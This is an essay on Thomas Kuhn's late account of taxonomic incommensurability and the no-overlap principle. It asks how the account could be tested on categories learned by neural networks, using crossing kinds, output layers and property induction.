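# Kuhn's taxonomic incommensurability and the categories learned by neural networks

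## What Kuhn came to mean by incommensurability, and what a trained model learns

Two systems of classification are taxonomically incommensurable when they sort the same things into kinds, the kinds of one partly overlap the kinds of the other, and neither can add the other's kinds without changing its own. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) developed the idea in roughly the last ten years of his life, mainly to explain why a modern reader cannot simply translate an old scientific text into present-day terms.

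Kuhn was thinking of human communities. But neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, also learn to sort things into groups, and their groups need not match the ones people use. To tell whether this mismatch is the kind Kuhn described, we need to know fairly exactly what he meant and what a network has learned after training.

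### How the idea narrowed

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where it means "having no common measure". If the two short sides of a right triangle are each 1 unit long, the longest side is √2 units long, and no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both 1 and √2. The philosophers Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend borrowed the term in 1962 for the relation between successive scientific theories. Kuhn recalled in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that problems in interpreting scientific texts had led each of them to it. Kuhn had read Aristotle's physics as a graduate student in the 1940s, and it seemed to him full of nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the apparent nonsense disappeared once he stopped reading "motion" as only change of place. Aristotle's word also covered growth,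 decay and other kinds of change.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn gave three reasons why supporters of rival theories talk past each other. First, they disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many rejected Newton's dynamics, for example, because it did not explain what causes the attraction between bodies. Second, they use old words in new ways. The people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves were not just wrong, because part of what they meant by "earth" was a fixed position. Third, they see different things in the same scene, so that one sees a body falling under constraint where the other sees a pendulum. Kuhn even said that they work in different worlds, though he admitted in the same passage that he could not explain this further.

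The term covered too much, and Kuhn spent the next thirty years narrowing it. In a postscript written in 1969, he emphasized how scientists group objects. After a revolution, they put some objects that used to belong to the same set into different sets, and they mostly keep the sets' old names. Chemists, for instance, moved the metals from the compounds to the elements. By the early 1980s, he was describing incommensurability as a failure of translation confined to a small cluster of terms that people learn together. One example is "phlogiston", the eighteenth-century chemists' name for what a burning body gives off. Explaining what phlogiston was requires "principle" and "element" in senses that modern chemistry does not have, and explaining those senses requires "phlogiston" again.

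Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, points out a gap in some of the intermediate versions, where Kuhn wrote as if a change of meaning were enough for incommensurability. It isn't enough, because translation may still be possible. If two words in a language swapped their meanings, a translator would only have to swap them back. And where one language has no single word for something, a phrase will often do. Kuhn also needs to explain why a phrase can't express the missing meaning, and a change of meaning alone doesn't explain that.

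Kuhn later located incommensurability in the structure of the classification itself. He dated a series of breakthroughs from 1987 and worked them into lectures, papers and a book he left unfinished. Commentators disagree about how new the result was. Sankey, writing before most of this material was in print, thought Kuhn's account already had little in common with his original one. Kuhn himself considered it a more exact statement of the original insight, and McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis had been local all along, so the taxonomic version did not weaken it. The dispute matters less than it might seem for the question about neural networks, because only the late version describes a relation that someone could check by going through the members of two kinds.

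### Kind terms and the rule against overlap

The late version of incommensurability depends on what Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, called kind terms, words such as "dog", "gold" or "planet" that sort things into kinds. They include names for natural things, artefacts and social categories. In English they are roughly the words that take the indefinite article, alone or in a phrase (a dog, a gold ring). Anyone who uses such a word properly knows that it names a kind. A community's kind terms form a structured set, mostly ordered from broader kinds to narrower ones, which Kuhn called a lexical taxonomy, or lexicon for short.

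Kind terms also obey what Kuhn called the no-overlap principle, under which two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. Dogs and mammals can share members because every dog is a mammal, but no dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring.

Kind terms need this rule because people use them to form expectations. The terms are projectable, which means that people can reasonably expect what they learn about one member to be true of the others. Mladenović (2022), in the *Editor's Introduction* to Kuhn's last writings, explains that mastering a kind term involves accepting some claims about how its members behave. For example, silver tarnishes and gold does not, so if one ring were a member of both kinds, its owner would have equally good reason to expect it to tarnish and to expect it not to.

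The rule also fits the way people learn these words. Most kind terms come in contrast sets, groups of terms that people learn together by telling the kinds apart. A child cannot learn what a swan is without learning that ducks are not swans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "liquid", "solid" and "gas" as another such set. But "force" and "mass" have no contrast set, and students learn them together with Newton's laws by working through problems. Mladenović reports that Kuhn had not settled whether the no-overlap principle covers all terms of this second sort, although he thought incommensurability in mature sciences occurs mainly among them. The principle is therefore most secure for words like "duck" and "swan", which are the kind that image classifiers mostly deal with.

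Kuhn uses the duck-billed platypus as an example of something that does not fit existing categories. It has fur and feeds its young on milk like a mammal, but it also has a bill and webbed feet like a duck's, and it lays eggs. Eighteenth-century European naturalists could not tell whether it was a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a hoax.

A new species of duck would have caused no such trouble. Someone would have coined a name and put it below "duck", leaving everything above unchanged. Suppose the naturalists had tried this with the platypus. If they put it below "mammal", they have a mammal that lays eggs, though they expect mammals to bear live young. If they put it below "bird", they have a bird with fur and milk. If they put it below both, "mammal" and "bird" share a member although neither contains the other, which the rule forbids. Coining the word "platypus" does not help, because the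 difficulty is in the existing terms one or more levels up. Zoologists eventually changed those terms. They now recognise a group of egg-laying mammals, the monotremes, and laying eggs no longer counts against being a mammal. This is why Kuhn said that a community in this position cannot just add new category words and has to redesign part of the taxonomy.

### Why translation fails and understanding does not

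The no-overlap principle, which made the platypus a problem within one community, also gives rise to incommensurability between two. Suppose that one community has a kind term that covers some, but not all, members of a kind in the second community's lexicon, along with some things outside that kind. (Kuhn thought that "planet" before and after Copernicus was a case.) To express the first community's statements in the second community's language, a translator would have to add the term to the second lexicon. The no-overlap principle forbids this, because the new term would share members with an existing term without either containing the other. So there are statements that make perfect sense in one community but that nobody can make in the other's language.

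Kuhn borrowed a simple example from the linguist John Lyons, the English sentence "the cat sat on the mat". French has several words for floor coverings, including "tapis", "paillasson" and "carpette". Whenever the English sentence is true, a French speaker can describe the scene correctly with one of these words. But no single French statement is true in exactly the situations where the English one is.

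The example works because the boundaries of the English and French words cut across each other. A large Persian carpet is a "tapis", but no English speaker would call it a mat, while a bristly doormat is a mat and the usual French word for it is "paillasson". If "mat" covered exactly what the three French words cover between them, French would only draw finer distinctions, and a French speaker could say "a tapis, a paillasson or a carpette" and lose nothing except brevity. Still, few expectations depend on whether something is a mat, and a patient French speaker could explain the meaning in a sentence or two. The example therefore shows how two sets of categories can fail to match, but gives little idea of why scientists would quarrel over a mismatch.

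None of this stops one side from understanding the other. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn argued that interpreting an old theory in a later language is possible and essential, but that translating it into that language is neither possible nor necessary. The historian instead learns the old lexicon as a second language, a process that Kuhn wrote "produces bilinguals, not translators". In the 1969 postscript he had advised people whose communication had broken down to become translators, but he later took that advice back. A bilingual speaker must keep track of which community the conversation belongs to, because a sentence from one lexicon may come across as a different statement, or as none at all, to someone who uses the other. The two lexicons also have to agree over most of their range, or a learner would have nowhere to start.

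Kuhn thought that incommensurable theories could still be compared, although many readers took him to mean the opposite. In a 1976 reply that Sankey quotes, he returned to the triangle, whose longest side can be compared with a short one to any desired precision even though no unit measures both exactly. Harvey Siegel, a critic, thought this came close to contradicting Kuhn's denial that such theories allow a "point-by-point" comparison. Sankey answers by distinguishing two kinds of comparison. When two theories share a vocabulary, one can assert the very sentence that the other denies. When their vocabularies differ in meaning, we can still find out which things each term applies to and compare the theories through the things that both theories refer to. This seems right, and it also makes the question about machines manageable, because two systems that share no terms can still be compared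 on the same photographs.

### What training leaves in a network

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "swan" or "goose". It contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the program receives pictures that people have labelled correctly, but nobody gives it a description of what a swan looks like. After each batch of pictures, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors.

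A language model takes in a passage of text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the words that came next get higher probabilities. The model has no list of kinds to choose from, but "swan" and "goose" occur in similar contexts, so a model that handles the two words similarly will predict better than one that learns each from scratch.

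Both sorts of network turn their input into lists of numbers, called representations, on the way to an answer. Each list can be treated as the position of a point, so one can measure the distance between two of them. Suppose a classifier encoded each picture in just two numbers, with one swan at (9, 1), a second swan at (8, 2) and a duck at (2, 8). The distance between the two swans is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, and the distance from the first swan to the duck is √(7² + 7²), or about 9.9. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The distances matter because later stages of the network compute the answer from these numbers alone, so two pictures with almost the same numbers will usually get almost the same answer, however different the pictures were. In this sense, training leads a network to treat some things as alike and others as different. The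 likeness is a matter of degree, and it depends on which stage of the network one looks at and how one measures distance.

In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn mentioned that he was experimenting with a computer program to study how people learn to see things as similar. The program turned a string of digits into a position in a space, where nearness stood for similarity. He expected that if the program was told which strings belonged together and which apart, it could work out a suitable transformation. This is close to how a classifier is trained. He also insisted that people who have learned to group things in this way need have no answer to the question "similar with respect to what?", since a swan just looks to them like the other swans. He thought such immediate recognition depends on empty space between the families. If waterfowl shaded gradually from geese into swans, people would need an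 explicit criterion to tell them apart.

Kuhn also said in his later work that members of a community need not have identical lexicons in their heads, only lexicons with the same structure. Two networks never have quite the same weights unless one is a copy of the other, and their representations can't be compared number by number. By Kuhn's standard, these differences alone would not make their taxonomies differ.

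The parallel leaves a good deal open. A cluster of nearby points is not by itself a kind in Kuhn's sense, because what is learned about one member of a kind must carry over to the rest. A network also does not obviously have a taxonomy with broader and narrower levels. And Kuhn tied the lexicon to a community whose members talk to and correct each other, whereas a single network is not a community. He did not require speech, though, since he supposed that animals have some such taxonomy too.

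### The question and the order of the steps

The question is whether the categories a classifier or language model has learned can be related to those of another system, human or machine, as "mat" is to "tapis", and whether the no-overlap principle would then keep each system from simply adding the other's kinds. Deciding a particular case takes several steps, each relying on the ones before it.

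1. State the no-overlap principle precisely enough that a given pair of kinds either passes or fails.
2. Decide which of the model's categories count as kinds at all.
3. Recover the order of broader and narrower kinds that the model has learned.
4. Apply both taxonomies to the same things, and count the pairs of kinds that share some members while each also has members the other lacks.
5. Rule out duller explanations of those pairs, such as plain mistakes, words with two meanings, or a change of context.
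6. Try to add the clashing kind to the system that lacks it, and see whether it fits in or forces a redesign, as the platypus did.

Even if a pair of kinds passed all six steps, there would still be a philosophical question about whether Kuhn's term applies to a system that may not belong to any community of speakers. No published study appears to have applied the whole sequence to a trained model, though researchers have carried out some of the steps separately and for other purposes.

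## Stating the no-overlap principle as a test

We can turn the no-overlap principle into a test by treating each kind as the set of its members. For any two kinds A and B in one taxonomy, the principle then requires that either they share no members or one contains all the members of the other. Mathematicians call a collection of sets that obeys this rule a laminar family.

Two kinds, A and B, break the rule when some things are in both, some are only in A and some are only in B. Such kinds cross, and three things are enough to prove it. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, gives the example of red things and round things. Some balls are both red and round, a fire engine is red but not round, and a snowball is round but not red. Proving that two kinds do not cross is harder, because the thing that would reveal a crossing may be missing from the collection examined.

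Two taxonomies clash when each satisfies the no-overlap principle on its own but their combined kinds do not. Kinds within the same taxonomy never cross, so any crossing must be between a kind from one and a kind from the other. Comparing a taxonomy of 20 kinds with one of 30 therefore means checking 600 pairs.

### The planets before and after Copernicus

In Ptolemy's astronomy, which put a motionless Earth at the centre, the planets were the seven bodies that wander against the fixed stars. In Copernicus's astronomy, they were the six known bodies that circle the Sun. Together the two lists contain eight bodies.

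| Bodies | Ptolemaic planet | Copernican planet |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | yes | yes |
| Sun, Moon | yes | no |
| Earth | no | yes |

Five bodies are on both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's lists of planets, two are only on Ptolemy's, and one, the Earth, is only on Copernicus's, so the two kinds overlap without either containing the other. If the Copernicans had only removed the Sun and the Moon, the new kind would have fitted inside the old one. Someone who compared the lists using only things visible in the sky would leave out the Earth and wrongly conclude that the old kind contains the new one. Someone comparing two classifiers could make the same mistake if the test photographs left out a case like the Earth.

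The Ptolemaic kind "planet" also crosses the Copernican kind "star". McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, points out that Copernican astronomy made the Sun a star and the Moon a satellite, which was a new kind of thing. So the Sun is both a Ptolemaic planet and a Copernican star. Mars is a Ptolemaic planet but not a Copernican star, and Sirius is a Copernican star but not a Ptolemaic planet. These two kinds would cross even if Copernican astronomy had not counted the Earth as a planet. Anyone who compared only kinds that share a name would miss this crossing, and the groups inside a neural network often have no names.

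### When one system only draws finer lines

Later astronomers divided the planets into small rocky ones, such as Mercury and the Earth, and giants, such as Jupiter and Saturn. This division refines the Copernican kind "planet" without breaking the no-overlap principle, because both new kinds lie wholly inside it. Copernicus could have accepted them without reclassifying any body.

It is easy to mistake a refinement for a clash. McDonough illustrates clashing taxonomies with two ways of sorting the letters A to E. In the article's text, System 1 has the groups {A}, {B} and {C, D}, and System 2 has {A, B}, {C} and {D}, with the whole set above them in both. These groups don't cut across each other, although McDonough says they do. {A} and {B} fit inside {A, B}, and {C} and {D} fit inside {C, D}. System 1 divides the first two letters more finely and System 2 the next two, so either system could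 adopt all the groups of the other. A classifier trained on many breeds of dog and few species of bird might differ from a birdwatcher in this way.

There is a real clash if System 1 has the groups {A, B} and {C, D} and System 2 has {A}, {B, C} and {D}. Each system is laminar, which leaves six pairs to check, each with one group from each system.

| | {A} | {B, C} | {D} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **{A, B}** | contains it | crosses | nothing shared |
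| **{C, D}** | nothing shared | crosses | contains it |

The group {B, C} shares B with {A, B} and C with {C, D}, but it neither contains nor fits inside either of them. It cannot be added to System 1 without dropping that system's own groups or the no-overlap rule. Group membership is less certain in real classifiers than in this toy case, so the comparison will need a measure that tolerates a few stray members.

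Not everyone agrees that refinements are harmless. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who worked out a formal version of Kuhn's late view in *Working in a New World* (1993), distinguished three ways the kinds of two sciences can be related. As Khalidi reports them, the kinds may overlap, the kinds of one science may subdivide the lowest kinds of the other, or the kinds may coincide. Hacking thought translation was possible only when they coincide. The lowest kinds of the old science have no scientific subkinds, so he reasoned that a new science that divides them has no exact equivalents for them.

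Counting a subdivision as a clash seems too strict. It depends on the idea that a science has lowest kinds that nobody may divide further, and McDonough notes that Hacking admitted he could not make clear, non-trivial sense of that condition. It also fits badly with Kuhn's view that naming a new species of duck leaves the rest of the taxonomy unchanged. So it is better to call a subdivision a refinement and reserve "clash" for crossings.

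### Hacking's definition of a taxonomy

Hacking defined a taxonomy as a class of kinds together with a relation, which we can read as "is a kind of". The relation is transitive, so if spaniels are a kind of dog and dogs are a kind of mammal, then spaniels are a kind of mammal. It is also asymmetric, so if dogs are a kind of mammal, then mammals are not a kind of dog.

1. The class has a head, a kind that is not a kind of anything else in the class, while everything else in the class is a kind of it.
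2. Every kind except the head is a kind of something in the class.

A larger system is "taxonomic" if it splits into a finite number of separate taxonomies of this sort and no kind falls under more than one head. Khalidi's example is biological classification, with animals and plants as its two heads.

As McDonough quotes them, these conditions do not by themselves rule out a crossing. Suppose "animal" is the head, "mammal" and "bird" fall under it, and "platypus" falls under both. The head is as required and every other kind is a kind of something, so the conditions are met even though Kuhn ruled out this arrangement.

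McDonough adds the missing condition when spelling out what the definition requires in practice, which is that of any two kinds under the same head, one must contain the other. This is too strong as worded, because dogs and cats are both under "mammal" and neither contains the other. The condition should apply only to kinds that share members, which makes it the laminar rule again. The set version is more useful for testing a pair of kinds, since it requires knowing only the members of each. Hacking's version will matter more for recovering which kinds a model places under which others.

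### Sciences whose kinds cross

The no-overlap principle may itself be wrong about science. McDonough's main counterexample is the periodic table, which sorts the chemical elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, and also sorts them by column into families with similar chemistry. Column 5A contains nitrogen and phosphorus, which are nonmetals, arsenic and antimony, which are semimetals, and bismuth, which is a metal. So bismuth is in both the family and the metals, nitrogen is only in the family, and iron is only in the metals. Some families do fit inside a broader kind, as the halogens, which are all nonmetals, do. But chemists rely on both classifications, and nobody thinks that one half of chemistry is incommensurable with the other.

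Many other categories overlap in this way. Some acids are strong electrolytes (compounds that split completely into ions when dissolved) and others are weak ones, and the same is true of bases. Some mammals are carnivores and some are not, and some carnivores are not mammals. Khalidi adds that fleas are both parasites and insects, while tapeworms are only parasites and flies are only insects.

Hacking had noticed one counterexample, the kind "poison", which includes arsenic, a mineral, and hemlock, a plant. To save the rule, he borrowed John Stuart Mill's idea of a real kind, one with an almost inexhaustible amount to discover about it, and denied that poisons are such a kind. McDonough objects that this does not help with metals and halogens, which are real kinds if anything is. It is also hard to see how anyone could know that there will always be more to discover about acids. And if chemists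 learned everything about strong electrolytes, they would hardly stop treating them as a scientific kind.

Hacking also appealed to the philosopher Fred Sommers, who argued that the predicates of ordinary language form a hierarchy. Khalidi notes that the psychologist Frank Keil found support for this idea in how children learn words. But Sommers's hierarchy is based on what a predicate can sensibly be applied to, while whether two categories cross depends on what they are true of. It makes sense to ask whether a cow eats meat, even though the answer is no. "Carnivore" and "mammal" can therefore fit Sommers's hierarchy and still cross.

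Kuhn's own qualifications provide a better defence. In "Afterwords", a reply to critics published in 1993, he distinguished normic kind terms, which carry expectations that allow exceptions, from nomic ones, which carry exceptionless laws, as "force" and "mass" do in Newton's physics. Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, concludes that for normic terms the ban on overlap must be weakened to cover only terms in the same contrast set. People learn what a mammal is by telling mammals from birds, reptiles and fish, and what a carnivore is by telling carnivores from herbivores and omnivores. Nobody learns either word by telling mammals from carnivores, so the two kinds can overlap without breaking the weaker rule. The same is true of a family of elements and the metals.

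Wang applies the no-overlap principle in full to nomic terms, whereas Mladenović reports that Kuhn was undecided about them. On both accounts, the principle holds within a contrast set. The labels of most image classifiers form something close to a contrast set by design, because each picture can receive only one label. The groups of pictures defined by these labels therefore cannot overlap, so finding no overlap between them is not a discovery.

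This defence has a danger that Khalidi describes for a similar one, the claim that kinds never cross within a single theory. Khalidi finds that claim plausible at first sight, and the Linnaean system in biology is an example. But without an independent way to tell where one theory ends and another begins, a defender could dismiss any counterexample by assigning the two kinds to different theories. Contrast sets also need to be identified independently. With people, we can look at how they learned the words. With a network, we would have to say which of its categories compete with each other before looking for crossings.

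### What dropping the internal ban costs

McDonough solves this by splitting the principle in two. One half forbids crossings within a single taxonomy, which McDonough calls internal overlaps, such as the problem raised by the platypus. The other half forbids crossings between two taxonomies, or external overlaps, as with the two kinds of planet. Kuhn never separated the halves. If every taxonomy has to be laminar, the external ban follows from the internal one, because a community that adopted a kind that crossed its own would break its own hierarchy. But chemists and biologists routinely ignore the internal ban, and incommensurability only concerns relations between different research programmes, so McDonough keeps only the external ban.

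This removes the counterexamples, but also Kuhn's explanation of why a community cannot simply add the foreign kind. If a taxonomy may contain crossing kinds, a Copernican could keep "planet" for the six bodies that circle the Sun and add a word, say "wanderer", for Ptolemy's seven. The two kinds would cross, as metals and the members of column 5A do.

The external ban then rules out too much. Suppose one group of chemists sorts the elements only into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, and another sorts them only by column. Each taxonomy is laminar and their kinds cross, so by McDonough's principle the two are incompatible. Yet the periodic table shows both classifications on one chart. McDonough might answer that these groups are not rivals, but then we need a criterion for rivalry beyond the fact that the kinds cross.

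Wang gives the best available answer, which is that two kinds clash when they create conflicting expectations about the things they share, as gold and silver would for a ring that was both. Wang's example is the Earth, but this is a mistake because the Earth was never a Ptolemaic planet. Mars is a better example, because it should travel around the Earth as a Ptolemaic planet and around the Sun as a Copernican one. Each expectation applies to a whole kind, so the conflict extends beyond the five shared bodies to the Sun, the Moon and the Earth. Bismuth creates no such conflict, because it can both conduct electricity, as expected of a metal, and have five outer electrons, as expected of a member of column 5A.

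According to Wang, the no-overlap principle follows naturally from the projectability of kind terms. The bismuth example suggests that this is only partly right. Projectable kinds can overlap, and the overlap becomes unstable only when the expectations they support conflict. Kuhn thought that when a community uses overlapping kind terms, either one term displaces the other or the community divides, and he saw such divisions as a cause of scientific specialisation.

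The imaginary Copernican can add "wanderer" to their lexicon, but only as a word for a list of seven bodies. Without Ptolemy's expectations about how those bodies move, the word would lose most of the use it had for him. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn accepted that a lexicon can be enriched with terms from another, but he thought that users must keep the added terms strictly apart and reserve them for a special purpose, as historians do when they write about the planets of the ancients. This leaves open whether a definition by list could count as a translation.

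McDonough compares two card games of the rummy family to explain, without relying on translation, why scientists have trouble with rival theories. Panguingue players may lay down three cards of one suit in sequence, but sequences do not count in Canasta. An experienced Panguingue player who tries Canasta may hold on to cards for a sequence, a mistake a beginner would never make. But the same player already has most of the skills that Canasta requires. On this view, incommensurability is a matter of habits and commitments that interfere with learning a new system, and differences in classification are only one source of it. This is a reasonable account of the scientists' trouble, but it changes the subject somewhat, because a learner's mistakes do not show that one system cannot include the other's kinds.

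For a trained model, the test therefore needs a second part. The first part is to find a crossing, with at least one thing that belongs to both kinds and at least one that belongs only to each. The second is to show that the two kinds compete, either because they belong to the same contrast set or because they lead to conflicting expectations about the things they share. Suppose a classifier had an internal group for animals photographed in water. It would cross "mammal", since a swimming otter is in both, a trout is only in the group, and a horse in a field is only a mammal. But the two would not compete any more than "mammal" and "marine animal" do, and biologists use both of those.

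### What the set version leaves out

Kuhn wrote that incommensurability arises from crossings between two taxonomies, and also from differences that violate the kind-label condition or a restriction on hierarchical relations. The kind label is whatever marks a word as a kind term, such as the indefinite article in English. A cluster of points inside a network has no such label, so we need a substitute before we can say that a model has kinds.

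Kuhn said he could not spell out the hierarchical restriction in that lecture. Hacking's definition may come close to what Kuhn had in mind, because Hacking was working from Kuhn's unpublished drafts. But the drafts were marked not for quotation, and Hacking cautioned that they might not contain Kuhn's considered opinions. Without the restriction, the test can show that two taxonomies clash, but not that they are free of every difference Kuhn cared about.

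Sets also record only which things belong to a kind. McDonough observes that "phlogiston" and "aether" may both refer to nothing, yet they were different scientific kinds with different roles. As sets, both would be the empty set, which is contained in every other set and so never partly overlaps one. One of Kuhn's own examples of incommensurability would therefore pass the test.

Wang describes another case that the test could miss, in which two taxonomies hardly overlap, as with traditional Chinese medicine, which uses yin and yang, and Western medicine. If the two sets of kinds have no members in common, no kind in one can cross a kind in the other. Neither problem is serious for image classifiers. Their kinds contain pictures, and when two classifiers must label every picture in the same set, some of their kinds must share members.

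### Same structure, different criteria

Kuhn also asked speakers in one community to agree on little besides category membership. Within the structure they share, they can recognise the same things by different signs. Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, quotes Kuhn's picture of a term as a node in a network, labelled with the criteria that a particular speaker uses. Another speaker may attach different labels to the same node. In a passage that Wang quotes, Kuhn explained that people can learn each other's criteria as they need them, whereas a difference in structure stops communication until one side learns the other's language.

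In *Dubbing and Redubbing* Kuhn compared this with maps of the United States. Two maps may give different coordinates for Chicago, but their users will still find the same city if both maps preserve the relative distances between places. By this standard, two classifiers could belong to one community even if one recognised swans by their necks and the other by their plumage.

The comparison with maps is stricter than the set test because it also covers relative distances. Two classifiers might sort every picture into the same groups, while one encodes swans close to geese and the other encodes them close to herons. Kuhn offered the maps only as a suggestive metaphor, so it would be risky to base a strict requirement on them. But the example shows that "same structure" must mean at least agreement about members.

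Different criteria can also produce different kinds when an unusual case appears. Suppose two classifiers learn from photographs in which every swan is white and every goose is grey. One comes to rely on white plumage and the other on a long neck, and both give the same label to every training photograph. Given a black swan and a white goose, the classifier that relies on necks labels both correctly, and the one that relies on plumage swaps them. Their "swan" kinds still share all the white swans, but each now has a member that the other lacks, so they cross. Wang explains that in a human community, people's expectations may differ as long as they would end up applying the term to the same things after learning from each other. Trained classifiers do not learn from each other, so these two would keep labelling the black swan differently until someone retrained at least one of them.

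## Deciding which of a model's categories count as kinds

To find out whether two kinds cross, we need to know their members, but a trained model does not come with a list of its kinds. We could treat several sorts of group as kinds. An image classifier has output labels, and a language model has the nouns it uses. In either network, inputs may also form clusters whose representations lie close together, and researchers can break the representations down into features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. These groupings can differ from one another. For instance, a classifier with no label for waterfowl may still encode ducks, geese and swans close together and far from everything else.

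Kuhn's account suggests how to choose between the candidates. A kind term is marked as naming a kind, it is projectable, and people learn it from examples, by contrast with neighbouring terms. We can ask how far each candidate meets these conditions, although Kuhn did not write them for machines.

| Candidate | Marked as a kind? | Learned by contrast? | Projectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output labels | Yes, by the designer | Yes | Not from the label alone |
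| Nouns | Yes, by grammar | Partly, through text | Often, and sentences can test it |
| Clusters | Only if later stages use them | Yes, where labels shaped them | Needs a test |
| Autoencoder features | Only if later stages use them | Only indirectly | Some, but many are properties |

### Groups without names

Nouns meet the first condition most easily. A language model writes "a swan" and "a gold ring" but rarely writes "a happy" without a noun after it, so its output at least follows the grammar that marks kind terms in English.

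Clusters and features have no grammar, so something else must determine which of them count as kinds. *Inductive Kinds*, an essay by the philosopher John Pollock, suggests one possibility. Pollock imagines a space in which we place objects according to the properties we believe they have. When we notice a cluster, we start a new kind, with its own memory location and its own term for thinking about the members. So a cluster counts as a kind only if the system also has, and uses, something that stands for its members.

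We can test whether a network uses a cluster by taking a picture from the middle of it, moving the picture's representation to the middle of a neighbouring cluster, and checking whether the network's later stages now process it like the pictures there. If their processing doesn't change, the researcher has found a pattern that the network doesn't use. This can easily happen, because many clustering procedures return as many clusters as the researcher requests.

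Sparse autoencoders deal with a different problem. A single number in a representation often has no clear meaning, because it may be high for several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the representations of the first. It might rewrite a list of 1,000 numbers as a list of 16,000, nearly all of them zero, and then try to rebuild the original 1,000. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

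(sum of squared rebuilding errors) + λ × (sum of the 16,000 entries)

The entries are never negative. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how strongly training favours zeros. Each of the 16,000 positions is a feature, and researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs for which its entry is highest. A photograph of a swan on a lake might have non-zero entries for long necks, white plumage and water.

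Features like these are properties, not kinds. "White" and "in water" can apply to the same picture, so they cross by design and don't compete. Other features look more like kinds, but the penalty can distort their membership. Suppose one feature represents birds and another represents robins. A photograph of a robin would activate both, and the penalty would count both. Training can lower the penalty by building what birds have in common into the robin feature and leaving the bird feature at zero for robins. Someone who used the bird feature alone to decide what the model counts as a bird would then wrongly conclude that it does not class robins as birds.

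### Labels that compete by design

The members of output labels are easy to list, which makes the labels seem the safest choice. But the classifier's last layer may determine in advance whether the labels can overlap. The classifier first computes a raw score for each label. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all labels. Others apply a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), to each label's score separately.

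| Label | Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan | 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Goose | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Duck | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

For the softmax column, the three powers are about 7.39, 6.05 and 0.37, which add up to 13.81, and 7.39 divided by 13.81 is 0.54. The shares always add up to 1 (apart from rounding), so one label's share can rise only if another's falls, and two labels can never both be above one half. The sigmoid values don't have to add up to 1, so several can be above one half at once. If we accept every label above 0.5, the same raw scores label the picture only as a swan under softmax, but as both a swan and a goose under the sigmoids.

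Softmax labels therefore obey the no-overlap principle whatever the classifier has learned. With sigmoids, an absence of overlap is more informative, but only if the people who prepared the training pictures judged each label separately. If they gave every picture one label and marked all the others as wrong, the classifier will have learned the exclusion from their labelling. Each picture should also show only one animal, because a photograph of a dog beside a cat would correctly get both labels even though no dog is a cat.

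Softmax has another drawback, which Kuhn described in a different context in his 1974 essay *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*. He imagined a boy, Johnny, who learns at the zoo to recognise ducks, geese and swans as three separate clusters. A philosopher then offers to replace Johnny's sense of similarity with boundaries. If the boundaries lie close to the clusters, the next swan may fall outside them. If they are wide enough to fill the space between the clusters, every possible bird gets a name, and Johnny loses the knowledge that there are no birds intermediate between swans and geese.

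A softmax classifier has boundaries of the wide sort. Its output depends only on the differences between scores, so raw scores of −5.0, −5.2 and −8.0 give the same 0.54, 0.44 and 0.03 as before, even though all three are low. The sigmoid values would all be below 0.01, and the picture would get no label. The empty space that Kuhn thought necessary between kinds may still exist in the representations, so they are a better place to look for it than the softmax output.

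Language models also use softmax to divide probability among possible next words. After "The animal on the branch is a", the words "robin" and "bird" compete for probability, although every robin is a bird. So competition between two words does not show that the kinds they name exclude each other. A better test is to ask the model whether a robin is a bird and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

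### What follows from membership

Besides naming birds, Johnny expects a goose to hiss and bite, and when he sees a swan he knows there must be water nearby. A classifier that returns "swan" has only sorted a picture. Its label may be useful to people who know about swans, but that alone doesn't show that the classifier has learned anything else that swans share.

To study how people generalize, psychologists use a task called property induction, in which they teach someone a new fact about one thing and ask whether it is also true of others. People who learn that robins have some unfamiliar substance in their blood more readily expect it in sparrows than in whales.

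We can put the same question to a language model, preferably with an invented substance, so that the answer cannot come from its training text. Suppose the model first gives a probability of 0.30 that sparrows have the substance and 0.15 that whales do. After it reads that robins have it, the probabilities rise to 0.70 and 0.20, an increase of 0.40 for sparrows and 0.05 for whales. The increase is a better measure than the final probability, which may partly reflect a general tendency to say yes about sparrows.

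In this example, however, resemblance alone could explain the result, because sparrows not only belong to the same kind as robins but also look much more like them than whales do. A stricter test would teach the model that whales have the substance, then compare how much it extends this to horses and to sharks. Sharks look more like whales, but horses are mammals too. A larger rise for horses would be good evidence that the kind "mammal" affects how the model generalizes.

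The choice of property also matters. If the new fact is about how whales cope with salt water, it makes sense to extend it to sharks first. "Mammal" and "marine animal" are both projectable, but for different properties, and we saw that such kinds can overlap without conflict. The test should therefore use properties for which the kinds being compared would lead to different expectations.

We can't state the new fact to an image classifier in words, so a researcher can keep the trained weights fixed and add one new output. The researcher then trains this output to be "yes" for a few photographs of robins and "no" for some photographs of furniture, and tests it on sparrows and whales. The furniture keeps the output from learning to be "yes" for everything.

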